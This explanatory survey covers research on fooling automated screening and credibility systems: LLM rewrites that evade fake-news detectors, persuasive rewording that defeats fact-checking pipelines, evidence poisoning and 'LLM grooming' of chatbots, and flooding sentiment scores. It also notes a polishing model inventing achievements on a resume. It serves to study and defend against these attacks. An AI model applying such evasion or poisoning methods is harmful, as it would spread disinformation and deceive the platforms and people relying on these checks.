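Other applicants lose through no choice of their own, because the software scrambles their text when extracting it. An applicant with a two-column template may never learn that this happened. In Chen and Xiao's results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, extraction damage changed the most decisions (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), paragraphs instead of bullet points (38%) and padding (25%). This order is tentative because the model barely beat chance at finding the better candidate.

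### Where editing ends and gaming begins

Correcting grammar, cutting repetition and choosing a layout that software can read are ordinary editing, even with an LLM's help. But applicants are gaming the score if they generate twenty versions of an already clear summary, run them through a model the employer is likely to use for screening, and submit the one that scores highest.

The winning version may be identical to one an honest applicant wrote on the first try, so an employer can't tell from the file which is which and has little basis for punishing either applicant.

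The line between editing and deception is easier to check, because it depends on facts. Chen and Xiao's automatic test is a reasonable model, since it checks that the required facts remain and that no unsupported skills appear. Applicants can cross this line without meaning to. In the polishing experiment by Xu and colleagues, the smallest model was instructed not to add achievements, but it rewrote a summary of 20 years in customer service to credit the applicant with "driving business growth".

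## How do false stories get past detectors that judge the text?

A detector that receives only the text of a story cannot check whether the events happened. It can only learn how the untrustworthy stories in its training data differ from the others in style, tone, topic and the habits of the outlets that published them. A propagandist can change those features while keeping the false claim, and an honest writer can share them by accident.

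### What the detectors learn

Much of the training data is not labelled for truth. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) covers four common tasks, each with its own definition of non-credible text.

| Task | What the detector receives | What counts as not credible |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | It comes from a source that journalists rated as hyperpartisan |
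| Propaganda | One sentence | It uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | The post spread a rumour without a reliable source |
| Fact checking | A claim and sentences from Wikipedia | The sentences refute the claim |

Of the detection tasks, only fact checking tests whether a claim is true, and its detector receives evidence along with the claim. The news task labels an accurate article as not credible if it comes from a hyperpartisan site. Some rumours turn out to be true, and a correct statement can appear alongside a propaganda technique. The examples labelled untrustworthy also tend to be about heated political subjects, so a detector may learn to flag text because of its topic.

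### Small edits and the BODEGA benchmark

Przybyła and colleagues turned these tasks into BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how well small edits can change a detector's verdict. It tests eight attack programs on four detectors: a small neural network called a BiLSTM, BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The attacker can see the detector's confidence and may send any number of queries. For each text,

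BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity is a score from 0 to 1 given by BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other and *n* is the length of the longer text. The final score is an average over all the texts, so failed attacks lower it.

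In one example, the BiLSTM classified a sentence about the "hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After 26 attempts, an attack program reversed the classification by changing the first word from "Despite" to "Given". This change requires six character edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character similarity is 0.95. If the semantic similarity were 0.8 (an invented figure), multiplying the two would give a score of 0.76. The researchers consider this a good attack, but the edit changes the hysteria from an objection to the writer's conclusion into a reason for it.

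The best-scoring attacks changed 90% of verdicts on hyperpartisan news, 84% on propaganda, 83% on fact checking and 62% on rumours. The table below shows the highest scores for attacks meant to make untrustworthy content pass as credible.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
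| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The paper's headline finding is that attacks were up to 27% more successful on Gemma than on BERT. This figure comes from the fact-checking row, where the score was 0.52 for Gemma and 0.41 for BERT. The gaps on propaganda and rumours are smaller. On whole news articles, the larger Gemma was much harder to fool than BERT, and the best attack needed about 2,300 queries per article, compared with 750 for BERT. Using a larger model therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but these results don't show that larger detectors are weaker in general.

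High-scoring attacks can also change the meaning of the text. The researchers read 80 of the best-scoring attacks on the BiLSTM and found that 14 had changed the meaning substantially. In one, the program changed the release year of a film in a claim from 1986 to 1987. This made the claim false, so the detector's new verdict was correct, but BODEGA still counted the attack as a success. Lower-scoring attacks probably distort the meaning more often.

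### Attacks with only 50 attempts

Przybyła allowed only 50 queries for TREPAT, an attack that combines small edits from an LLM's rephrasings, because social networks reportedly let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The best instruction to the LLM was to write in a style unlike the original, which meant informal for news and encyclopaedia text and formal for tweets. The choice of LLM mattered little, and even a model with one billion parameters was competitive.

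The table shows the share of verdicts that TREPAT and the word-substitution method BERT-ATTACK each changed when BERT was the detector. The last column is for a simpler version of TREPAT that uses each rephrasing whole.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small edits | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact checking | 41 | 31% | 44% | 64% |
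| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 19% | 30% |

Long texts are harder for every method, but TREPAT still works on some of them. Whole rephrasings change more verdicts than small edits, but how much meaning they lose depends on the text's length. On single sentences of propaganda, rephrasings had a semantic similarity to the original of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for small edits. On news articles, the figure for rephrasings was 0.90, probably because most of the article was unchanged.

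Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the strongest rival method, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They found its fact-checking texts less natural than the rival's, partly because the LLM repeated information. These judgments are relative, so a preferred text may still have lost something important.

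A real propagandist would still face two obstacles. TREPAT needs the detector's confidence as a number, but a user normally learns only whether a post stayed up. LLMs also tend to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which can make the new version useless for an inflammatory story.

A persistent attacker can use what they learn from one story on the next. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion built a program that learns from its earlier successes and failures against the same detector, and it produced better texts with fewer queries. Updating the detector often would make what the program had learned less useful.

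### Borrowing a reputable outlet's style

An attacker can also ask an LLM to rewrite a false story in the style of a respected news outlet. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested this on 13 detectors. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite false articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

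F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 67%. Wu and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for true articles and for false articles. Their test sets were half true and half false, so random guessing would score about 50%. The three datasets are PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (reliable news mixed with satire, hoaxes and propaganda).

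| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87% → 76% | 74% → 71% | 82% → 52% |
| LLaMA2-13B, with no training for the task | 63% → 33% | 54% → 26% | 71% → 33% |
| SheepDog, the researchers' defence | 88% → 81% | 76% → 74% | 93% → 86% |

RoBERTa fell almost to the level of guessing on LUN. LLaMA2 did worse than guessing on all three datasets, so the new styles must have pushed it towards the wrong answer. It lost 38 points on LUN, the largest drop in the study.

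These drops overstate what a propagandist would gain, because half of such a drop can come from true articles rewritten as tabloid stories, which a propagandist has no need to do. The experiment is better evidence of how much detectors depend on style than of how many false stories would get through.

SheepDog trains on three versions of each article: the original, a sober rewrite and a sensational rewrite. Training penalizes it for wrong verdicts, as usual, and also when its predictions for the rewrites differ from its prediction for the original. It also learns to predict an LLM's reasons for calling a story false, such as a lack of credible sources. Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog's score on the altered LUN articles fell from 86% to 53%, while removing the reasons lowered it by less than one point.

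SheepDog uses a fixed set of tones. AdStyle, the defence that Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, developed, searches for rewrites that the current detector finds difficult. Training runs for ten rounds. In each one:

1. An LLM receives earlier rewriting instructions, with a score for how much each confused the detector, and proposes 30 new ones.
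2. The program tries them on 30 articles.
3. It selects three instructions that confuse the detector, keep the meaning and differ from one another.
4. It rewrites the training articles with those three and trains the detector on the results.

The instructions soon become stranger than anything a person would likely try. One asks for "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror".

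Park and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random false story as more suspicious than a random true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On PolitiFact stories rewritten in the styles of four newspapers and broadcasters, the average AUC was 0.85 for an ordinary detector, 0.90 for SheepDog and 0.94 for AdStyle. On GossipCop, AdStyle scored only slightly higher than SheepDog (0.872 against 0.867). AdStyle helped most when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training articles, it reached 0.78 and SheepDog reached 0.65.

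GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and most of the attacks, so a detector might have learned only that model's habits. Park and colleagues tested this with attacks written by Google's Gemini-Pro. AdStyle still scored 0.91 on PolitiFact, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary detector, so its advantage does not depend entirely on facing the LLM used in training.

### Changing only the emotion

Changes in tone can still mislead a detector trained against borrowed styles. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) asked an LLM to make articles positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts. When they made true stories negative and false ones positive, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81% to 60% on PolitiFact and from 74% to 58% on GossipCop. SheepDog, which is trained against borrowed styles,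 lost 11 points on PolitiFact and 6 on GossipCop.

Some of that loss may be legitimate, because a true story is no longer entirely true once a quotation in it has been distorted. An expert compared ten articles of each kind with the originals and found that three of the negative versions had changed a fact, often by altering a quotation. The expert found no such changes in the neutral versions.

The researchers then tested how each tone affected LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had no special training for the task. The counts below are calculated from the verdict changes the researchers reported. PolitiFact's test set has 45 false and 45 true articles, and GossipCop's has 792 of each.

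| Version | PolitiFact: false articles caught | PolitiFact: true articles flagged | GossipCop: false articles caught | GossipCop: true articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 0 | 267 | 159 |
| Positive | 25 | 12 | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 30 | 13 | 505 | 431 |
| Neutral | 16 | 5 | 201 | 162 |

Emotional wording of either kind made the model more likely to flag both true and false stories, while neutral wording helped false stories pass. A propagandist could therefore evade this detector more often by writing neutrally, but the gain would be modest because the model already missed more than half the false stories in their original form.

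AdSent, the researchers' defence, has an LLM rewrite every article in a neutral tone, for training and before each verdict, so that the detector relies much less on differences in emotion. On PolitiFact, AdSent was 90.0% accurate on the original articles and 87.8% on the neutral versions, while SheepDog fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On the neutral versions, the two differed by only four articles out of 90.

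The difference is much larger on neutral GossipCop articles, where AdSent scored 79.4% and SheepDog scored 51.9%. The LLaMA model that AdSent uses scored 52.5% without task training, so training clearly helped. But this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from neutral wording, because it does not include a LLaMA trained on the original articles.

SheepDog's failure on GossipCop also complicates the finding that detectors treat neutral stories as true. It flagged 96% of the false neutral articles but accepted only 7% of the true ones, so it treated nearly all neutral articles as false. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that training a detector to withstand changes of style does not fully prepare it for changes of sentiment. Another possibility is that SheepDog reacted to traces left by the LLM that rewrote the articles.

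### True stories that an LLM has polished

Detectors can learn to treat an LLM's style as a sign of falsehood. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on true and false articles written by people and false articles written by ChatGPT. None of the true articles came from an LLM, so any trace of an LLM in the training data always meant that the article was false.

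The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. On GossipCop, the largest RoBERTa detector accepted 81% of true articles in their original wording but only 24% after paraphrasing. If a newsroom polished its copy with ChatGPT, such a detector would flag about three in four of its true stories. The other detectors accepted between 31% and 58% of the paraphrases.

The remedy was to add paraphrased true articles to the training data. All ten detectors then accepted at least 89% of the paraphrases. The RoBERTa detector accepted 91%, and the share of human-written false stories it caught rose from 78% to 84%. The main comparison leaves out false stories by ChatGPT. The detectors had caught nearly all of these before the retraining, probably partly because of the same shortcut, so they may catch fewer after it.

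This also explains an apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found that rewriting by an LLM helped false stories escape detection. Their ordinary detectors were trained on the original articles, so they hadn't learned to associate an LLM's style with falsehood, as Su's had. Whether rewriting helps or hinders a false story depends on the detector's training examples, which an attacker usually can't find out in advance.

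The experiment used ChatGPT in 2023, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. The underlying problem would remain with any training set in which most LLM-written articles are false, and it would do more harm as more journalists use LLMs to edit accurate reporting.

### Comments and sharing networks

Some detectors also use the replies below a story or the accounts that share it. This makes them less dependent on the article's style but gives the attacker something else to manipulate. Park and colleagues describe Malcom, a program by Le, Wang and Lee (2020) that writes comments designed to change a detector's verdict without changing the article.

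The most direct way to design such a comment is to inspect the detector and find the words that change its score, but an outsider cannot do that on a commercial platform. Przybyła and colleagues describe the alternative of training a substitute on the same data as the real detector and attacking the substitute. The attacker still needs access to that data, or to something close to it.

BODEGA's rumour task gives a rough idea of how hard it is to change a verdict based on a whole conversation. Rumour threads were the hardest texts to attack when any change of verdict counted as a success. The researchers suggest that each reply carries its own signs of credibility, so the attacker has to alter many of them. The benchmark lets the attacker rewrite other people's replies, whereas a real attacker can only add new ones and may need many accounts to outweigh the rest.

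Sharing networks are open to a similar attack. If a detector trusts stories that spread among accounts with a record of sharing reliable news, a propagandist could run accounts that share accurate stories for months and then use them to spread a false one. Researchers have used software agents that learn by trial and error to simulate groups of malicious users. These attacks take more preparation than a rewrite, but changing the article's style would not reveal or prevent them.

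Someone could also use the same methods to suppress an accurate report, by filling its replies with comments typical of hoaxes or by having accounts known for spreading hoaxes share it.

### Coded words on real platforms

People who spread health misinformation use a simpler method, code words, which requires no access to a detector. In 2021, NBC News reported that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook had renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party", and that members wrote about dancing when they meant getting vaccinated. In 2022, the BBC reported that other groups used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine".

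People also avoid filters by altering spellings, which a filter can often reverse by turning digits and symbols back into the letters they resemble. But nothing about a carrot suggests a vaccine, so a detector would have to learn that code from the conversations around it, and the group could then switch to another.

This kind of evasion would score poorly on BODEGA. Replacing "vaccinated" with "danced" changes the meaning for any reader who does not know the code, so the semantic similarity would be low even though members understand the post. The main weakness of coded language for a propagandist is also that outsiders miss the meaning. It works inside a group that already shares the belief, but a stranger will probably think the post is about dancing.

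## Is a detector that checks evidence harder to fool?

Checking evidence makes it harder for false claims to pass as true, if good evidence exists and the detector finds it. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had an LLM reword false claims in persuasive language. About 31% of the reworded claims fooled a detector that received only the claim, compared with 4% to 7% for one that also received the right passages from Wikipedia. An attacker can get around this protection by wording the claim so that a search misses those passages, or by publishing false pages for the search to find.

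### One false claim in a fact-checking pipeline

A fact-checking pipeline works in four stages, and a chatbot that searches the web does much the same when someone asks it whether a story is true.

Take the claim that Russia has captured Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. This has not happened, and only Russian state-aligned sites report it, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index. A post containing the claim could get past each stage of a pipeline:

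1. **Finding the claim.** The post is about a general's career and mentions Volnoye in passing. The program checks a sentence about the general instead.
2. **Retrieving sources.** The post refers to "a village in the east", so the search finds nothing specific. If the post names Volnoye, the search mostly finds the Russian Ministry of Defence's announcement.
3. **Comparing.** The search also finds a list of recently captured settlements, and Volnoye is not on it. A person might take that as a reason for doubt, but the list contains no sentence that contradicts the claim.
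4. **Giving a verdict.** The program reports that it has too little evidence, and the platform leaves the post unlabelled.

GDI asked Mistral Large, an LLM with web search, eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye. The answers ranged from a plain yes to a reply that there was no evidence, citing the village's absence from an independent list of captured settlements. The same pipeline can therefore get the same claim right or wrong by chance.

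The wording of a claim can affect several stages of fact-checking at once. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) studies claims designed to mislead both the system's choice of search terms and its reasoning about the search results.

### Ten attempts and a yes-or-no answer

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on four pipelines, using 500 political statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The attacker learned only whether the pipeline classified a statement as true or false, and had ten attempts at each. One LLM rewrote the statement, and another revised the first one's instructions after each failure. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that were hard to read or changed the meaning. Each statement cost 30 to 50 cents to attack.

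| Pipeline | How it finds evidence | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success | Attack success after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Live web search | 86.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | Google search | 71.2% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | Google search | 82.4% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | Word matching | 61.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The success rates appear to be shares of the statements that each pipeline had classified correctly before the attack. If so, Verifact and ICL classified only half of all the statements correctly after the attack, and Perplexity 69%. Even before the attack, Verifact and ICL were less accurate than a program that always answered "false" would have been, because roughly 85% of the statements were false.

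Most of the attack's success came from rewriting statements and trying again. With fixed instructions, it worked on 15% to 36% of statements on the three modern pipelines, and revising the instructions added 4 to 10 percentage points. Older word-level attacks such as TextFooler succeeded less than 4% of the time on those pipelines, but the comparison is uneven because these attacks need confidence scores and had to be developed on a substitute model.

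The attacker could not see which component had failed, so Bethany and colleagues inferred it from the successful rewrites. ClaimBuster, the oldest system, often found no match for a reworded statement and returned "not enough information". The researchers counted this as an error, so its 97% does not mean that it accepted nearly every false claim as true. On the modern systems, successful rewrites were about 50% longer than the originals, contained more hedging words such as "reportedly" and "potentially", and had a college reading level, up from roughly eighth grade. The researchers suggest that length and hedging interfere with the search for evidence, while complex sentences interfere with comparing the claim to that evidence.

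They also attribute Perplexity's resistance partly to its live search and higher accuracy. But Verifact and ICL also search the live web through Google, and Verifact was easier to fool than ICL despite being more accurate. Four systems are too few to establish which features make a detector harder to fool.

Hedging can also change whether a claim is true. "Crime doubled last year" may be false while "crime reportedly doubled last year" is true, because someone did report it. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and helped check that they kept the original meaning, and no person reviewed the successful ones. *AtomEval* (2026) warns that studies of this kind overstate attack success when they count rewrites that no longer make the same claim. The attacker also tried to make true statements look false, and the paper on the attack does not report the two sets of results separately, so the share of false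 claims that passed as true is unknown.

As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had an LLM simplify each statement before the pipeline checked it. This cut the attack's success by 40% to 65% (last column of the table). However, the attacker had not designed the rewrites to survive simplification, and the paper does not report how simplification affects the pipelines' accuracy on ordinary statements. The researchers suggest combining simplification with tools that detect altered text and check whether a pipeline's answers are consistent.

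### Persuasive wording

Leite and colleagues rewrote claims using 23 persuasion techniques in six groups, from name-calling to appeals to authority. The claims came from two collections based on Wikipedia: FEVER, which has short claims, and FEVEROUS, which has longer claims and more evidence for each. People checked 690 of the rewritten claims against the evidence, and the researchers dropped eight techniques that too often changed whether a claim was true or false, leaving 15 techniques in five groups.

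The detector, built on RoBERTa, received the correct evidence for every claim, as if the search had worked perfectly. Its accuracy still fell from 94% to 76% on FEVER and from 89% to 73% on FEVEROUS, averaged over all the techniques. A neutral paraphrase by the same LLM lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Two larger detectors, built on LLMs with seven and eight billion parameters, lost a similar amount of accuracy.

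These five techniques were the most effective at making false claims pass as true when the detector had the evidence:

| Technique | What it does | Success on FEVER | Success on FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Replaces specific details with vague ones | 38% | 15% |
| Repetition | Repeats parts of the claim that are true or irrelevant | 25% | 10% |
| Slogan | Shortens the claim to something like a headline | 7% | 18% |
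| Flag waving | Appeals to national loyalty | 10% | 6% |
| Appeal to popularity | Presents the claim as widely accepted | 5% | 6% |

Obfuscation might change "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months", so that no sentence in the evidence directly contradicts the new figure. Personal attacks and changes of subject often fooled the detector when it had no evidence, but they had almost no effect once it did.

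The average success rate of 4% to 7% is reassuring only if the attacker has a single attempt. If each of 15 versions had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁵). When the researchers picked the most damaging of the 15 versions for each claim, 76% of false claims passed on FEVER and 43% on FEVEROUS. An attacker would not need confidence scores to do this, because any version that changes the verdict is enough.

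Access to evidence also made the detector more likely to reject true claims after persuasive rewording. The detector with evidence rejected 39% of the true FEVER claims it had accepted before the rewording, compared with 22% for the detector without evidence. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 45% and 30%. The detector seems to have treated a poor match between claim and evidence as a sign of falsehood. An honest writer with a colourful style could therefore fare worse under a system that checks evidence.

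In practice the search would not work perfectly either. Leite and colleagues measured the share of the needed Wikipedia pages that appeared among the top five results. Persuasion techniques lowered this share by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points for BM25, which matches words, and 8 to 12 points for Contriever, which compares meanings. Searching by meaning therefore helps, but obfuscation alone lowered the share by 54 points for BM25 and 44 for Contriever, because a vague claim contains little to search for.

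Obfuscation may have succeeded partly because some rewritten claims were no longer clearly false. The researchers kept any technique that preserved the original label in more than 80% of the checked rewrites. Less than 1.5% of the rewrites switched between true and false, so most of the others that lost their original label had presumably become too vague to judge. Leite and colleagues cite research showing that human fact-checkers also disagree about vague claims.

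### Planting false evidence

None of these attacks tampers with the evidence. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, left the claim unchanged and altered the evidence instead, which is called evidence poisoning. They added machine-written documents to the collection the system searches or inserted machine-written sentences into documents already there. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes planting misleading evidence from camouflaging relevant evidence so that the system no longer finds it.

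An attacker may need very few documents for poisoning to work. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of LLMs that answer from a searchable collection, in which planting five documents gave the attacker a 90% success rate. A search program ranks pages mainly by relevance, so a false page written about one specific claim can outrank an accurate page about the wider subject.

A closed collection lets the operator control who adds documents. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, so an attacker needs no access to the fact-checking system.

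### Are Russian networks publishing for chatbots?

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, concluded that the network's real target was software. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The pages could influence a chatbot through its training data or its web searches, but only the second is evidence poisoning in the sense above.

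NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of 450 answers and rebutted them in 48%. Fifty-six answers, including some that rebutted the claim, linked to Pravda articles.

The 34% depended heavily on the choice of prompts. A third of the prompts asked about the claim neutrally, a third were leading prompts that assumed it was true, and a third imitated a propagandist trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. NewsGuard later told the German broadcaster DW that the neutral and leading prompts had produced wrong answers in around 16% of cases (Walter and Muros, 2025, *Fact check*). If that means 16% of the answers to those prompts, the propagandist prompts must have succeeded about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, they succeeded about 53% of the time. Either way, they produced more than half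 of the false answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim.

They attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all the links appeared in answers about narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories. This fits their explanation, but the comparison is weak evidence because only three of the 13 prompts were about broad, widely debunked claims. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can look for data voids and fill them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research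 suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

GDI tested this weak point by asking only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

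*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest audit and covers a much wider range of questions. It used 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, with a third of prompts designed to elicit them | 450 | 34% |
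| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts about false claims, mostly narrow ones | 416 | 5% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10%, even on propaganda topics |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show whether chatbots improved or got worse between audits. Greene and Shapiro give the best guide to what someone asking about the war in Ukraine would usually encounter, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions. GDI's figure is a better guide to what a propagandist could achieve by choosing the topic carefully.

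Performance also varies by product. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly rebutted falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) casts doubt on both grooming and data voids as general explanations. The study covered 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where there was no void to fill, and did not become more common before the vote. The answers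 were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated.

The evidence that the Pravda network has changed what chatbots commonly tell people is therefore weak, but this does not show that poisoning is harmless. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without giving their source. Demos also describes propagandists placing false material on sites that look credible, where a search for known Pravda addresses would not detect it.

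### Training a detector against an evolving forger

A detector can also learn to use evidence better. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector against an LLM that kept improving its fake news. The LLM changed facts in real articles, such as names, figures or outcomes, while keeping their news style. The detector received each article with three related passages from a collection of about 811,000 news stories.

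Training ran for five rounds, each with 500 fake and 500 real articles. After each round, the program identified the words that had most influenced the detector and turned them into written criticism for the forger. The forger also received examples of fakes that had fooled the detector. The detector then trained on the new batch.

The researchers repeated this with three small LLMs as the forger. The table shows the range of AUC scores, where random guessing scores 0.5. The last column is for fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which they did not use in training.

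| Training method | Without retrieval | With retrieval | With retrieval, unseen attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of fakes | 0.57–0.59 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 |
| New fakes each round, same forger | 0.51–0.60 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 |
| RADAR | 0.60–0.68 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.69–0.70 |

Without retrieval, most of the detectors were not much better than guessing. The fakes kept the tone of real news, so detectors that rely on style had few cues to use. Retrieval raised RADAR's score by 0.07 to 0.15, while training against an evolving forger added 0.03 to 0.07 over training against a fixed one. The advantage held on fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, so the detector had not just learned to recognize the forger it trained against.

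Even so, an AUC of 0.70 means the detector rates a random true story as more suspicious than a random false one about 30% of the time. A platform could not safely remove articles based on its scores. Ma and colleagues used one dataset and did not repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The benefit of retrieval also depended on how much wording the retrieved passages shared with the article. When there was little overlap, the AUC was 0.61 with or without the passages, but when there was more, retrieval raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.11. The researchers did not plant any false stories in the collection, so the experiment does not test how well retrieval works with poisoned sources.

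### Does retrieval only move the weakness?

Retrieving evidence makes a detector less vulnerable to manipulation, but much of the remaining vulnerability moves to the sources. This favours the defender on well-covered topics, because a propagandist who could once fool a detector by changing an article's tone must now hide the claim from the search or compete with many accurate pages.

Blocking bad sites may not help much where accurate pages are missing. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim went from 10 to 13, a difference too small to mean anything. The claims could still reach the model through other sites.

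Publishing a correction doesn't always solve the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published its fact checks.

A detector may find no evidence that directly refutes a claim like the capture of Volnoye. When GDI asked Claude about this claim, Claude attributed it to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation. A pipeline that outputs only "true" or "false" cannot report that a claim is unconfirmed. If a pipeline does have a label for unconfirmed claims, the platform still needs a rule for handling posts that receive it.

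## Can social media sentiment scores be faked?

A social media sentiment score is usually an average over many posts. An attacker can raise or lower it by fooling the software on individual posts, or by flooding the sample with posts that do not reflect anyone's real opinion. Flooding requires no knowledge of how the software works, and it can make the score misleading even if the software scores every post correctly.

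Look-alike letters and substituted words only work by making the scorer misclassify a post. Training a model to resist them does not help against a flood of fake posts, because even a perfect scorer would count a fake post that reads "never eating there again" as negative.

Attackers who flood a platform with posts can exploit a sentiment scorer's ordinary mistakes, at least where the score counts reposts. If the scorer rates sarcastic praise as positive, an attacker can raise a company's score by reposting real customers' sarcasm. If it rates friendly messages in a certain dialect as hostile, reposting those messages lowers the score. The scorer may also count customers as critics when they quote a boycott slogan to reject it, so reposting their messages could lower the score too.

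### How few posts it takes

Suppose that 10,000 genuine posts about a company average +0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an attacker adds 500 posts that score −0.90. The new average is

(10,000 × 0.10 − 500 × 0.90) / 10,500 = 550 / 10,500 ≈ +0.05.

The fake posts are less than 5% of the sample, yet they halve the score. In general,

change in the average = *s* × (*f* − *g*),

where *s* is the fakes' share of the final sample, *f* is their average score and *g* is the genuine average. Halving sounds dramatic partly because the genuine average was close to zero. If the company's score normally moves by 0.10 from one day to the next, nobody may notice a drop of 0.05. Bringing the average down to zero would take about 1,100 fake posts, or 10% of the sample.

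### Medians, caps and account history

An operator can replace the average with a median, count only one post per account, or give less weight to accounts with little history. Each method's drawbacks depend on who posts, so the table uses an invented example. Of the 10,000 genuine posts, 6,000 are neutral and score 0, 2,500 are positive and 1,500 are negative. Among the genuine users, 400 post five times each and everyone else posts once. New accounts write 1,500 of the genuine posts, with an average score of −0.20. The attacker uses 25 new accounts, each posting 20 times.

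| Method | Score without fakes | Score with 500 fakes | Genuine opinion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.10 | +0.05 | None |
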